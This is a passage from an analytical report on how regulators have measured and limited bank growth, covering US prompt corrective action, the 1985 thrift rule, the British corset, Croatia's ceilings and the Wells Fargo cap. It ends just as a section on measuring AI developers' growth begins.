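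This could cost the example bank only a small amount. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), small banks rated 1 or 2 pay an initial rate of between 0.05% and 0.18% a year while the insurance fund is below 2% of insured deposits. The FDIC applies the rate to roughly a bank's assets minus its equity, which is $117 million for the example bank in year 2. Moving from the lowest rate to the highest would cost the bank about $150,000 a year, compared with a profit of $1 million. Growth is only one of several factors in the rate, so growth alone would normally add much less.

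A premium lets a bank with good lending opportunities keep growing if it is willing to pay. It applies while the bank is still sound, without an examiner having to decide to act. But a charge this small is unlikely to deter managers who expect large profits from new loans. Whether or not the premium changes banks' behaviour, it helps the insurance fund collect more from riskier ones.

Charging for growth also gives banks a reason to dispute how the FDIC measures it. FDIC (2023) is a decision on a premium appeal by a small bank that had bought assets and deposits as part of what it called a realignment. The purchase raised the bank's one-year growth rate and its premium, and the appeals committee upheld the increase. A case manager reviewing a GMS flag could have considered why the bank had grown, but a formula can account for such reasons only through rules set in advance.

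### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's assets roughly tripled, from about $71 billion at the end of 2019 to about $211 billion at the end of 2021. Technology companies and their investors deposited large amounts of cash, and the bank put much of it into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023, and the bank failed.

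The Federal Reserve, Silicon Valley Bank's federal supervisor, published a review of its own work seven weeks after the bank failed. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew in size and complexity, and that when they did find problems, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them. It blamed the bank's managers first, for failing to handle basic interest-rate and liquidity risks.

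Supervisors could hardly have missed growth on that scale, but they did not lower their ratings in time. They rated the parent company's governance as satisfactory through 2021 and downgraded it to deficient only in August 2022, after the deposit boom had ended and the bonds had lost much of their value. The bank had also passed $100 billion in assets by 2021, which moved it to a supervisory team for larger banks. The new team needed time to make its own assessment while the risks were growing.

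The usual warning signs for bad loans were of little help at Silicon Valley Bank, because its main losses were on bonds. GMS would have suited the bank better in some respects, since it gives most weight to total assets and counts long-term securities. But its 1997 definition of volatile liabilities leaves out large uninsured deposits that customers can withdraw on demand, which were the deposits that left the bank.

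In the review, the Fed also criticises a change in supervisory policy. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, wrote in the covering letter that this shift "impeded effective supervision by reducing standards", among other effects (quoted by bankregblog in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*). This claim is harder to establish than the dates of the ratings, and Barr was criticising policies from before he took the job in July 2022. The Fed also cautioned that staff had prepared the review in less than seven weeks and that longer work might reach different conclusions.

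### Acting before losses appear

Supervisors are better at recognising a bank that is close to failure. In *Supervising Failing Banks* (2025), Correia, Luck and Verner find that US supervisors anticipate most failures accurately, and that stricter supervision makes troubled banks recognise more losses, pay lower dividends and close sooner. This reduces the cost to the deposit insurer, but the banks also lend less. These results concern banks already in poor condition, so they don't show that supervisors can identify dangerous fast growers several years earlier.

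Supervisors may also lack the legal authority to act at that stage. In October 2025 the FDIC and the OCC proposed a narrower definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice", the main legal ground for formal action against a bank. Under the proposal, a practice would have to depart from prudent standards. It would also need to have already caused material financial harm or, if it continued, be likely to cause such harm or put the insurance fund at material risk of loss.

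Growth alone would rarely meet that test while profits are high and borrowers are paying. Only about 2% of the fastest-growing banks fail within five years. Many more suffer some losses, but an examiner would still need evidence about the particular bank to call material harm likely. Loan files that show falling lending standards might provide that evidence. Under the proposed definition, supervisors could still use growth to decide which loan files to read first.

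## Why do intervention ladders restrict growth at an early stage?

A supervisor who wants to slow a profitable, fast-growing bank needs evidence that this particular bank is heading for trouble. Supervisors no longer need that evidence once a bank's capital falls below a legal minimum. The US intervention ladder, prompt corrective action, then automatically stops the bank's total assets from growing, whether or not growth contributed to its problems.

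### The steps of the US ladder

Section 1831o of Title 12 of the U.S. Code sorts banks into five categories by capital and leaves most of the thresholds to regulators. The table shows the thresholds for national banks as of June 2026, from *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
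|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |

The first three columns show capital as a share of risk-weighted assets. Common equity is the narrowest measure of capital, tier 1 adds some preferred shares, and total capital adds items such as long-term debt that ranks behind deposits. The leverage ratio divides tier 1 capital by average total assets. To stay in either of the top two categories, a bank must meet all four of that category's minimums. A bank is in the fifth category, critically undercapitalized, if its tangible equity (roughly, equity without items such as goodwill) is 2% of total assets or less.

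In year 3, the example bank's equity is 4.9% of its assets, so its leverage ratio would still make it adequately capitalized, although its risk-based ratios might put it in a lower category.

No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. An undercapitalized bank must file a plan for restoring its capital within 45 days, and the regulator then generally has 60 days to decide on it. According to the FDIC's staff manual, *Prompt Corrective Action* (2019), the plan must rest on realistic assumptions, be likely to succeed and not appreciably increase the bank's risk, and any company that controls the bank must guarantee that the bank will comply with it. An undercapitalized bank also needs approval before it buys another company, opens a branch or enters a new line of business.

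The growth clause applies at this same step. An undercapitalized bank's average total assets in a calendar quarter may not exceed its average total assets in the previous quarter unless all of these conditions hold:

1. The regulator has accepted the bank's capital plan.
2. Any increase in total assets is consistent with the plan.
3. The bank's ratio of tangible equity to assets rises during the quarter, fast enough for the bank to become adequately capitalized within a reasonable time.

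The freeze starts as soon as the bank has notice of its category, which can be the day its quarterly accounts are due. If the bank and the regulator both use all the time they normally have, the bank must wait 105 days before it can grow. The ceiling on average assets can also fall. If average assets drop from $100 million to $97 million, the next quarter's ceiling is $97 million.

This clause restricts a bank's growth when its capital ratio is low. Even a bank that hasn't grown for ten years comes under the limit if a recession destroys enough of its equity.

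At the next step down, for significantly undercapitalized banks, the regulator must take at least one action from a longer list. It can order the bank to sell new shares, merge, pay less interest on deposits, drop a risky activity or replace its managers. It can also restrict growth more tightly or make the bank shrink. The regulator must use certain of these powers, including a forced share sale or merger, unless it finds that they would not help, but it can choose whether to tighten growth limits. Senior executives can't receive bonuses or raises without approval. An undercapitalized bank that fails to file an acceptable plan, or to carry it out, faces the same treatment.

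Once a bank is critically undercapitalized, the regulator has 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship, or to document why another action would work better. In a conservatorship, the authorities run the bank themselves. If the FDIC is the conservator, nearly all the rules for undercapitalized banks stop applying, but the clause restricting growth remains in force.

### Credit unions, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

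Congress created a similar ladder in 1998 for credit unions, which are non-profit cooperatives that take deposits from their members. The U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action* section for credit unions generally bars a credit union with net worth below 6% of assets from increasing its average total assets. The exceptions are close to those for banks, but they require net worth to rise at the rate in the credit union's own plan. An undercapitalized credit union also may not increase its total lending to members' businesses. The bank clause has no equivalent limit on lending, so a bank can keep its total assets level while replacing safe bonds with risky loans.

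Growth is a particular problem for weak credit unions because they can't sell shares and have to build net worth from earnings. The law requires credit unions that are not well capitalized to set aside at least 0.4% of assets a year. A credit union with net worth of 5.5% of assets that sets aside the minimum and doesn't grow will reach 6% in about 15 months. If its assets instead grow by 8% in the first year, its net worth ratio falls to just under 5.5% (5.9/108), despite the money it set aside.

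The clause for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large companies that buy mortgages from lenders, is almost identical to the one for banks. It appears in the U.S. Code's *Supervisory actions applicable to undercapitalized regulated entities*. Congress added it on 30 July 2008, and the government took control of both companies less than six weeks later, so the clause had little chance to work. The U.S. Code's *Supervisory actions applicable to significantly undercapitalized regulated entities* covers the next step, at which the regulator can ban growth or order the company to shrink. The regulator can also limit obligations that don't appear on the balance sheet, which a limit on assets alone wouldn't cover.

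### What growth does to a capital ratio

Suppose a bank has equity of $3.8 million and assets of $100 million. Its leverage ratio is 3.8%, just below the 4% minimum. The table shows what happens if only its assets change.

| | Equity ($ million) | Assets ($ million) | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.8 | 100 | 3.8% |
| After growing by 20% | 3.8 | 120 | 3.2% |
| After shrinking by 5% | 3.8 | 95 | 4.0% |

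If the bank grows by 20%, its capital ratio falls most of the way to the next category, which begins below 3%, even if every borrower pays on time. Shrinking by 5% returns it to the 4% minimum without new capital. The third condition in the growth clause follows from the same arithmetic, because the ratio rises only if equity grows faster than assets. If the bank's plan allows it to expand to $102 million in assets, it needs $4.08 million in equity to reach 4%.

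Selling assets raises a bank's capital ratio only if the loss, as a share of the book value sold, is smaller than the ratio. If the bank sells loans that it carries at $5 million for $4.7 million, it loses $0.3 million of equity, and its ratio falls slightly to 3.7% (3.5/95). A weak bank has a low ratio and often has loans that nobody wants to buy at full value, so forcing it to sell can make it weaker, a risk that capping its assets at their current level avoids.

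### Why the limit comes early

The ladder's general purpose under the statute is to resolve banks' problems at the least long-term cost to the deposit insurance fund. The statute gives no reason for putting the growth limit before the harsher steps, but there are several good ones.

One reason is the dilution shown in the table. When a bank grows without adding equity, its failure can cost the insurer much more. If the bank above loses 4% of its $100 million in assets, the $4 million loss exceeds its equity by $0.2 million. If it first grows to $120 million and then loses 4%, the $4.8 million loss exceeds its equity by $1 million, five times as much. This is true even if the new loans are no worse than the old ones and growth doesn't predict anything.

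Owners of a weak bank also have a reason to gamble. Suppose a bank can raise $20 million of insured deposits and use it for loans that will either earn $4 million or lose $6 million, with equal odds. On average the loans lose $1 million, so owners who bore the full loss would refuse. But the owners can't lose more than their equity, and the insurer bears any loss beyond that.

| Equity before the bet ($ million) | Equity if it wins | Equity if it loses | Average change for owners | Average cost to insurer |
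|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 2 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3.8 | 7.8 | 0 | +0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | +1.5 | 2.5 |

The same bad bet is unattractive to owners with $8 million at stake, slightly attractive at $3.8 million and very attractive at $1 million. This is an argument for stopping growth before equity is almost gone. The growth clause blocks the easiest way to make the bet, which is to fund it with new deposits. A bank could still sell $20 million of government bonds to make the same loans, but that would lower its risk-based ratios, and the regulator can order it to give up activities that are too risky.

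A freeze on total assets is also easy to check. The bank averages its total assets at the close of each business day in the quarter, and nobody has to judge whether its loans are good. Averaging makes it harder to hide growth by moving assets off the books for the last day of a quarter. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which then regulated savings associations, let its regional directors use average assets if they suspected manipulation of quarter-end figures (*Regulatory Bulletin 3b*, 1996).

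Finally, regulators can lift a growth limit if a bank turns out to be sound, and the bank can start expanding again the following quarter. A forced merger or closure is almost impossible to reverse. A mistaken growth limit still does some harm, because borrowers the bank turns away may not come back, but the harm is modest. This matters at the early steps of the ladder, where mistakes are more likely because many banks will recover.

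### Where the idea came from

The ladder owes much to two American economists, George Benston and George Kaufman, who proposed what they called structured early intervention and resolution in 1988. Regulators had left many insolvent savings and loan associations open during the 1980s, and the losses kept growing. Their plan sorted banks into bands by capital. As a bank's capital fell, regulators would first be allowed, and later required, to impose restrictions. They would close the bank while it still had some equity, so that its shareholders, rather than the deposit insurer, bore the losses.

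The plan depended on measuring capital accurately. Benston and Kaufman wanted banks to value their assets at market prices so that losses would show up quickly. Congress adopted the structure of their plan in 1991 but kept ordinary bank accounting, in which managers have some say over when a loss appears. It also allowed banks to operate with less capital than the two economists intended.

In the same year, Congress's auditors at GAO made a different proposal, for tripwires that would force regulators to act on specific unsafe practices. GAO's *Bank Supervision* found that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of 72 cases. Banks with capital problems were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers, although this may be partly because regulators used those powers where they expected them to work. GAO complained that regulators concentrated on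 shortages of capital instead of their causes.

The 1991 law included both approaches. According to GAO's *Deposit Insurance*, Congress paired the capital ladder in section 38 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act with standards on other matters in section 39.

### Growth as a concern in itself

Growth is one of those other matters. The U.S. Code's *Standards for safety and soundness* requires regulators to set a standard for asset growth at every insured bank, including well-capitalized ones. The version they adopted is in the Federal Register's *Standards for Safety and Soundness* (1995). A bank's growth should be prudent and take account of:

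- where the money for it comes from, how volatile that funding is and how the bank uses it
- any increase in credit risk or interest-rate risk
- the effect on the bank's capital.

The standard contains no maximum growth rate. Most commenters on the draft thought a numerical limit would be too restrictive. The regulators wrote that asset growth doesn't necessarily cause problems, but that unplanned or badly managed growth can be a concern. They intended the standards to identify problems before a bank's capital declines, which the capital ladder can't do.

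The standard is much weaker than the ladder's growth clause. A regulator that finds a bank's growth imprudent may ask for a plan to correct it, normally due within 30 days. The regulator must order the bank to fix the problem only if the bank fails to submit an acceptable plan or to carry it out. The regulator may then freeze the bank's average total assets or limit how fast they rise.

Section 39 originally required regulators to set a maximum for doubtful assets relative to capital and a minimum for earnings, which would have worked somewhat like GAO's tripwires. Congress removed this requirement in 1994, before the final standards took effect. It also allowed regulators to issue standards as guidelines, which lets them decide whether to ask for a plan.

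Fast growth triggers a mandatory response in one narrow case. If a bank fails certain standards, doesn't correct the problem and had "extraordinary growth" in the 18 months before, the regulator's order must include at least one of a growth limit, a higher equity ratio and a cap on deposit interest rates. For state banks supervised by the Federal Reserve, eCFR's *Filing of safety and soundness compliance plan* defines extraordinary growth as an increase in assets of more than 7.5% in any quarter, excluding approved mergers.

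That trigger does measure the rate of growth, but it is weak. Growth of 7.5% a quarter compounds to about 34% a year, so the example bank would not meet it if its 26% growth were spread evenly over the year. The definition also covers only banks that are not well capitalized. A well-capitalized bank could double in size in a year without meeting it, even though growth is most useful as a warning during boom years, when capital still looks healthy.

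The FDIC had earlier considered a trigger that used growth alone. Its proposal in the Federal Register (1989) would have required banks to give notice before growing by more than 9% in any three-month period, and to wait 30 days before starting any special funding scheme for rapid expansion. The proposal used growth mainly as a signal, since the notice would have given supervisors time to ask questions before banks made the new loans.

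### The limit arrives late

The main criticism of the ladder is that it acts early only relative to its own later steps. Capital is a lagging indicator, so a limit tied to it takes effect after the losses. GAO made this case in its 2011 review. By then, more than 300 banks had failed since 2007, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion. According to American Banker's summary of the review, *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels*, the ladder had done little to save troubled banks or contain their cost.

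Late timing weakens the growth clause in particular. Failing banks are typically shrinking by the time their capital runs short, so the clause usually applies to banks that have already stopped growing. They made their bad loans years earlier, when the clause did not apply.

Defenders of the ladder can fairly reply that the growth clause is meant to stop a weak bank from adding to the insurer's eventual losses, not to prevent bad loans, and that a late limit can still help with this. On that view, something else has to deal with the boom. The clause also matters most for the minority of weak banks that would try to grow out of trouble, and average figures for failing banks are a poor guide to how that minority behaves.

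Federal Reserve OIG (2011) concluded that regulators had applied the ladder appropriately, but that its reliance on capital and the sudden, severe downturn had both made it less effective. A slower decline would have given banks more time to raise capital after the first warning. But the severity of the downturn doesn't answer the criticism of the ladder, since a system meant to limit losses has to work in the periods when most losses occur.

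Raising the capital thresholds would make the ladder act sooner. Regulators partly did this in 2013, when they raised the tier 1 minimums and added the common equity measure. But a higher threshold still depends on managers recognising losses. If a bank reports equity of 4.3% of assets and has put off recognising losses worth 0.5% of assets, its true ratio is 3.8%, and the growth clause should already apply.

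Other proposals would add triggers that move before capital does. According to CLMR's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Reports to Congress on Prompt Corrective Action* (2011), GAO recommended a change in this direction, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior US regulators, reported to Congress in December 2011 on steps that regulators could consider. *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec, 2016) recommends a coverage ratio for non-performing assets as an early warning that depositors could also follow. Bad loans usually rise before reported capital falls, so this ratio should give more notice, but the warning would still come well after the lending boom.

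Rapid growth would give the earliest warning, but it would be a poor trigger for an automatic freeze on expansion, because nearly all fast-growing banks survive and would lose business under such a rule. A well-capitalized bank can also absorb more of its own mistakes. At a bank with very little capital, restricting growth makes sense even if the bank would have survived, because every dollar of expansion leaves the deposit insurer with less protection.

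Regulators can already restrict growth before a bank becomes undercapitalized. They can apply the growth clause for undercapitalized banks to an adequately capitalized bank that is in an unsafe condition or hasn't corrected a poor rating for its loans, management, earnings or liquidity. In a 2009 letter, *The Use of Volatile or Special Funding Sources by Financial Institutions*, the FDIC told banks rated 3, 4 or 5 that it expected them to limit growth. The Office of Thrift Supervision's 1996 policy was that regional directors should generally restrict growth at any savings association in a "troubled condition", even if its capital was adequate.

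These powers address much of the complaint about timing, if regulators use them. But they depend on officials choosing to act against a bank that may still be profitable, the kind of decision the automatic steps were meant to replace.

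## Have limits on bank growth worked?

Regulators have limited bank growth with automatic formulas and with orders aimed at a single bank. Their purposes have differed, and a limit can achieve one of them without advancing the others. The US savings and loan regulator wanted to protect its deposit insurance fund. The Bank of England wanted to slow the growth of the money supply, and Croatia's central bank wanted to restrain a credit boom. The Federal Reserve wanted one large bank to repair its management.

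### Fast-growing savings institutions, 1985

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and mostly made home loans. High interest rates left many of them insolvent in the early 1980s, and Congress and the regulators responded by relaxing the rules on thrifts' capital and investments. The industry's assets then grew by 56% in three years, more than twice as fast as banks' assets, according to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*. Empire Savings, a Texas thrift, grew from about $13 million in assets in 1981 to more than $300 million in 1983, and failed in March 1984.

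The capital rules allowed such growth with little added capital. A thrift needed net worth (roughly, equity) of 3% of its liabilities, but it could average those liabilities over five years. Thrifts insured for less than 20 years could meet the requirement gradually. In Federal Register (1985), the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated thrifts, described a thrift with more than $119 million of liabilities that had grown by over 950% in less than two years. It needed only $91,000 of net worth, or less than 0.1% of its liabilities. The example came from a study that opponents of tighter rules had submitted.

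The Board's new rule took effect in March 1985. It phased out both concessions for most thrifts and charged more capital for faster growth:

| Annual growth in liabilities | Net worth required on the added liabilities |
|---|---|
| 15% or less | 3% |
| 15% to 25% | rising from 3% to 5% |
| Above 25% | 5% |

A thrift with more than $100 million of assets also needed its regional supervisor's approval to grow its liabilities at an annual rate above 25% for two quarters in a row. For example, if a thrift with $200 million of liabilities wanted to add $60 million in a year, it needed approval and $3 million of net worth to support the increase. Thrifts that fell short of their capital requirement could grow only by the interest they credited on existing deposits.

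Of the 313 comments on the proposal, 139 opposed it and 15 endorsed it. The critics included the economists Alan Greenspan, later chair of the Federal Reserve, and George Benston, who helped devise the intervention ladder three years later. They argued that thrifts had to grow to replace old fixed-rate mortgages with assets that better matched their deposits. The Board replied that one thrift could grow by outbidding its rivals for deposits, but the whole industry couldn't grow out of its problems because higher interest rates would bring in little new savings. A thrift could also correct the mismatch by selling assets or shrinking.

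Growth slowed sharply in the year the rule took effect. The table uses FDIC figures, with growth rates calculated from year-end assets. A thrift is insolvent here if its liabilities exceeded its assets, excluding goodwill and other intangibles.

| | 1983 | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in all thrifts' assets | 19% | 20% | 9% | 9% | 7% | 8% |
| Assets of insolvent thrifts ($ billion) | 285 | 360 | 358 | 343 | 354 | 297 |
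| Estimated cost of the year's failures ($ billion) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 5.7 | 46.7 |

The FDIC attributes the slowdown to the growth limits. The timing fits, and the assets of insolvent thrifts also stopped rising, as would be expected from the tighter limit on weak institutions. But at about the same time, the Board also restricted direct investments in property and shares, tightened accounting rules and moved its examiners to the regional Home Loan Banks to escape federal limits on examiners' pay and numbers. A comparison of thrifts just above and just below the $100 million line would help separate the effect of the approval rule from the effects of these other changes, but the FDIC's history doesn't include one.

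The cost of failures kept rising because thrifts had already made many of the bad loans and property prices then fell. The insurance fund also had only $5.6 billion at the end of 1984, too little to close the insolvent thrifts. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, whereas the crisis eventually cost about $160 billion. That total doesn't show that the growth limits failed, because the cost might have been even higher without them, but such limits can do little about losses that already exist.

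A thrift could also do harm without growing. Insolvent thrifts offered high interest rates to keep their depositors, and healthy banks and thrifts in Texas had to match them, paying an extra half a percentage point or more. The rule also exempted thrifts with less than $100 million of assets from the approval requirement, and a larger thrift could grow quickly in one quarter if it slowed in the next. The tighter limit applied only to thrifts that reported too little capital, and lenient accounting let many thrifts report more capital than they had.

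The limits on weak thrifts lasted longer than the boom. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board's *Policy Statement on Growth for Insured Institutions* (1988) replaced an October 1985 memorandum and focused particularly on insolvent and undercapitalized institutions. Congress abolished the Board in 1989, but its successor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, kept the option of limiting a troubled thrift's growth to the interest credited on its deposits.

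The FDIC insured savings banks, a similar kind of institution, and it too let some weak ones stay open, with much better results. The national commission gave growth restrictions as one of several reasons. But the FDIC also relied less on lenient accounting and had enough money to close the worst cases, so growth limits can't fully explain the better results.

### The British corset, 1973–1980

British bank lending to the private sector grew by 33% in 1973, and banks funded it by bidding for large deposits. The Bank of England responded with the supplementary special deposits scheme, nicknamed the corset. It set an allowed growth rate for each bank's interest-bearing liabilities, mainly sterling deposits. A bank that exceeded the allowance had to place part of the excess with the Bank of England, where the money earned no interest.

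The penalty rose with the size of the excess. The table shows the bands from November 1974. The last column assumes that a bank pays 13% on its deposits, about the level of interest rates at the end of 1973, and ignores other reserve requirements.

| Excess over the allowed level | Share of the excess deposited at no interest | Cost of the money left to lend |
|---|---|---|
| First 3% | 5% | 13.7% |
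| Next 2% | 25% | 17.3% |
| Anything more | 50% | 26% |

A bank that went slightly over its limit faced little extra cost. In the top band, however, it had to raise £2 of deposits for every extra £1 it lent, which doubled the cost of funding the loan. Few borrowers would pay enough to make that worthwhile, so the top-band penalty worked almost like a ban.

The Bank of England imposed the corset three times. The figures below come from its own review, *The supplementary special deposits scheme*. Bank bills are short-term company debts that a bank has guaranteed.

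| | Dec 1973 – Feb 1975 | Nov 1976 – Aug 1977 | June 1978 – June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth allowed at first | 8% over six months | 3% over six months | 4% up to autumn 1978 |
| Largest total of penalty deposits | £6 million | £1 million | £456 million |
| Bank bills held outside banks, beforehand | £350 million | £320 million | £150 million |
| Bank bills held outside banks, at their highest or at the end | £500 million | £430 million | nearly £2,700 million |

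The Bank of England concluded that the scheme was largely effective in containing large deposits. In all three periods, the interest rates on those deposits fell relative to banks' lending rates, which suggests that banks were bidding less aggressively. But the Bank imposed each corset alongside other measures, such as higher interest rates or cuts in public spending, and it acknowledged that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. Demand for credit also weakened during the first two periods, so penalties may have been low in those periods partly because banks had little reason to exceed their limits.

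Bank bills were one way round the limit. Suppose a company wanted to borrow £1 million and an investor had £1 million to deposit. Normally the bank would take the deposit and make the loan. Under the corset, the company could instead issue a bill promising to pay £1 million in a few months, which the bank guaranteed and the investor bought. The company got its money and the investor got something almost as safe as a deposit, but the bank's balance sheet showed neither a loan nor a deposit. The bank still had to pay if the company defaulted, so it kept the credit risk while its measured growth fell.

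Banks and their customers also avoided the limits in other ways. Small banks were exempt and grew disproportionately fast in the third period. After Britain abolished exchange controls in October 1979, customers could use sterling accounts abroad. The Bank's governor asked British banks not to avoid the corset by booking business offshore, but the request couldn't bind foreign banks.

The limits shifted some growth to periods when they were not in force. Between the second and third corsets, banks expected the limits to return and had reason to raise the level from which growth would be measured. Their interest-bearing liabilities grew by 21%, compared with 14% for the broader money supply. The Bank countered this by basing the third corset on an average from earlier months. When the scheme ended, these liabilities rose by about 14% in the month to mid-July 1980, while bank bills held outside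 the banking system fell by £1 billion.

The Bank could have counted bank bills towards the limit, but it thought borrowers would then have moved to markets that were harder to measure, such as direct lending between companies. In its view, a temporary limit can have a real effect because alternative markets take time and money to set up. People have time to set them up if the limit is permanent, and banks have a reason to expand before the limit returns if it is repeatedly lifted and reimposed.

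### Croatia's credit ceilings, 2003 and 2007

In 2003, and again from 2007, Croatia's central bank imposed extra reserve requirements on each bank's loan growth above a set limit. Like the corset, this made fast growth expensive without banning it. But it applied to lending, not to deposits as the corset did, so a bank could not escape it by changing how it funded its loans.

Kraft and Galac, in the World Bank working paper *Macroprudential regulation of credit booms and busts*, assessed the ceilings together with Croatia's other measures from the same years. Banks also had to hold reserves against increases in their foreign borrowing, keep a minimum of liquid foreign currency and meet higher capital requirements. The measures were more effective in making banks hold more capital and liquid assets than in slowing credit growth and inflows of foreign money. The larger buffers seem to have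 helped the banks through the financial crisis.

These results don't isolate the effect of the lending ceilings. Kraft and Galac warn that the measures overlapped substantially, which complicates statistical estimates. Higher capital requirements would have strengthened banks even without a limit on lending, so the benefit in the crisis is better evidence for capital buffers than for lending ceilings.

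Borrowers could also bypass Croatian banks. A company refused a loan at home could often borrow from a foreign bank or a non-bank lender, but few households could. A ceiling on domestic banks' growth therefore restricts household borrowing more than company borrowing, even where the company loans are riskier.

### The cap on Wells Fargo, 2018–2025

In February 2018, the Federal Reserve ordered Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, to stop growing until it improved its governance and controls. The order followed a scandal in which employees had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The Fed cited widespread consumer abuses, and the order was unrelated to fast growth or low capital. The bank also agreed to replace four directors that year. The cap kept its total assets at about $2 trillion, according to *Wells Fargo Free To Grow After Fed Ends $2T Asset Cap* (Jarvis and Hill,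 2025).

This was a fixed ceiling on size, so it became tighter over time. If prices rise by 3% a year, a fixed ceiling falls by almost a fifth in real terms over seven years. Like the growth clause for weak banks, it did not stop the bank from replacing safe assets with riskier ones.

Under the order, the restriction would last until Wells Fargo had improved its governance and risk management and completed an outside review of the changes. Federal Reserve (2025) announced on 3 June that the bank had met these conditions, more than seven years after the order. The rest of the order stayed in force until the bank had completed a second outside review and shown that the improvements were effective. Federal Reserve (2026) ended the order on 5 March and said the repairs had "spanned nearly a decade".

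The cap gave the bank a strong reason to finish this work because a cap, unlike a one-time fine, costs shareholders more each year that the bank delays. It weighed on the bank's valuation throughout, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wells Fargo's Asset Cap Lifted by Fed* (2025), and the shares surged when the Fed lifted it, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025).

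It is less certain how much of the repair the cap caused. Wells Fargo also faced fines and public criticism, and there is no comparison bank that went through the same scandal without a cap. The repair took seven years, which is slow given such a strong incentive, although the Fed's standard for lifting the cap may have been demanding. Critics doubted that the bank had changed enough. Just after the cap ended, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote a letter listing further cases against the bank, including a $35 million fine from the securities regulator for failing to act in investment clients' best interest. Some of these cases may concern conduct from before the repairs, so they are weak evidence about the bank's controls in 2025.

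### Prompt corrective action and banks already in decline

The growth limit in prompt corrective action is harder to judge, because it usually applies to banks that are already shrinking and might have shrunk just as much without it.

Suppose banks that fall just below a capital minimum shrink by 6% over the next year, while banks with similar losses that stay just above it shrink by 5%. The difference suggests that the rule accounts for one percentage point of the first group's decline. A researcher who looked only at that group would attribute all 6% to the rule.

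Even that comparison can mislead. Managers can postpone recognising a loss to keep their bank above the line, so some banks just above it may be weaker than they look. Other banks may raise new capital early to avoid the restrictions. They never fall below the minimum, so a study of banks near the line could miss the ladder's main benefit.

The effect on the cost of failure is also hard to isolate. The insurer's heavy losses after 2007 don't show what the failures would have cost without the ladder. Correia, Luck and Verner found that stricter supervision of troubled banks saves the insurer money, but their result doesn't show how much of the saving, if any, came from limiting growth.

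### Slower growth, lower risk and repair

The table compares the four cases on what each limit achieved.

| | Did growth slow? | Did risk fall or move? | Did firms repair what was wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US thrifts | Yes, by about half, alongside other reforms | Existing losses remained, and insolvent thrifts raised costs for others | Many stayed insolvent |
| British corset | Deposits covered by the limit probably grew more slowly | Some credit risk stayed with banks but left their balance sheets | Repair was not an aim |
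| Croatia | The measures as a group were less effective here | Banks became more resilient, probably because of larger buffers | Banks held more capital and liquid assets |
| Wells Fargo | The cap held total assets down | No clear measure | Yes, in the Fed's judgment, after more than seven years |

The limits had the clearest effect on the quantity that regulators measured, but this can be misleading. Under the corset, a bank could meet its target by guaranteeing a loan instead of making one. A limit on total assets is harder to avoid than a limit on one kind of deposit, but it would not have covered those guarantees either.

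Whether a firm could fix its problems depended on its finances. Wells Fargo was profitable and could pay for years of work on its controls. A thrift could escape the tightest growth limit by meeting its capital requirement, so it too had a reason to fix its problems. But investors were unlikely to put new money into a deeply insolvent thrift, because much of that money would only have covered old losses. For those thrifts, a growth limit could at best contain the damage until the insurer could close them.

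### What growth limits cost

A growth limit stops good loans along with bad ones. Suppose a limit prevents a bank from making $100 million of new loans, of which $6 million would have defaulted, with half of that recovered. The bank avoids $3 million of losses but turns away borrowers who would have repaid $94 million. Those borrowers lose $14 million of credit if other lenders make $80 million of the loans, and the full $94 million if nobody else lends to them.

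A limit on one bank hurts borrowers less than a limit on every bank. Most customers Wells Fargo turned away could try a competitor, although some would have had to pay more or start again with a lender that didn't know them. Under the corset, all but the smallest British banks faced limits at once. Large companies could still borrow by issuing bank-guaranteed bills, but households and small firms could not easily do the same. Such ways around the limit weakened it, but they also reduced the harm to borrowers, mainly large and creditworthy ones.

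Limits can also protect established firms. The corset held a new, efficient bank to the same growth rate as an old one, and smaller, specialised banks complained that it discriminated against them. Building societies, which were outside the scheme, attracted more personal savings than the banks. Each group held about £17 billion in 1973, but by 1980 the societies had £42 billion and the banks £30 billion. Tax treatment may also have helped the societies. After the corset ended, bank lending for house purchase grew at an annual rate of 52% between May 1980 and November 1981. At least some of those borrowers had probably wanted a bank mortgage earlier.

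The thrift industry raised a similar objection to the 1985 rule, warning that it would reduce the supply of mortgages. The Board answered in the Federal Register that fast-growing thrifts put a much smaller share of their money into home loans than the average thrift did. Benston argued that the total amount of their home lending mattered more than the share, since a thrift that doubles in size can make more home loans even if they become a smaller share of its assets. The Board replied that the deposits behind this growth could have come from other thrifts, which would have used more of them for mortgages. Settling the dispute would have required knowing where the fast growers' deposits came from and what the thrifts that lost them would have done with the money.

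## How can the growth of an AI developer be measured?

Banks report their assets and loans every quarter in a standard format, but AI developers don't publish equivalent reports, so outsiders have to estimate their growth from power capacity, chip sales, test scores and company announcements. Some of these estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Training compute

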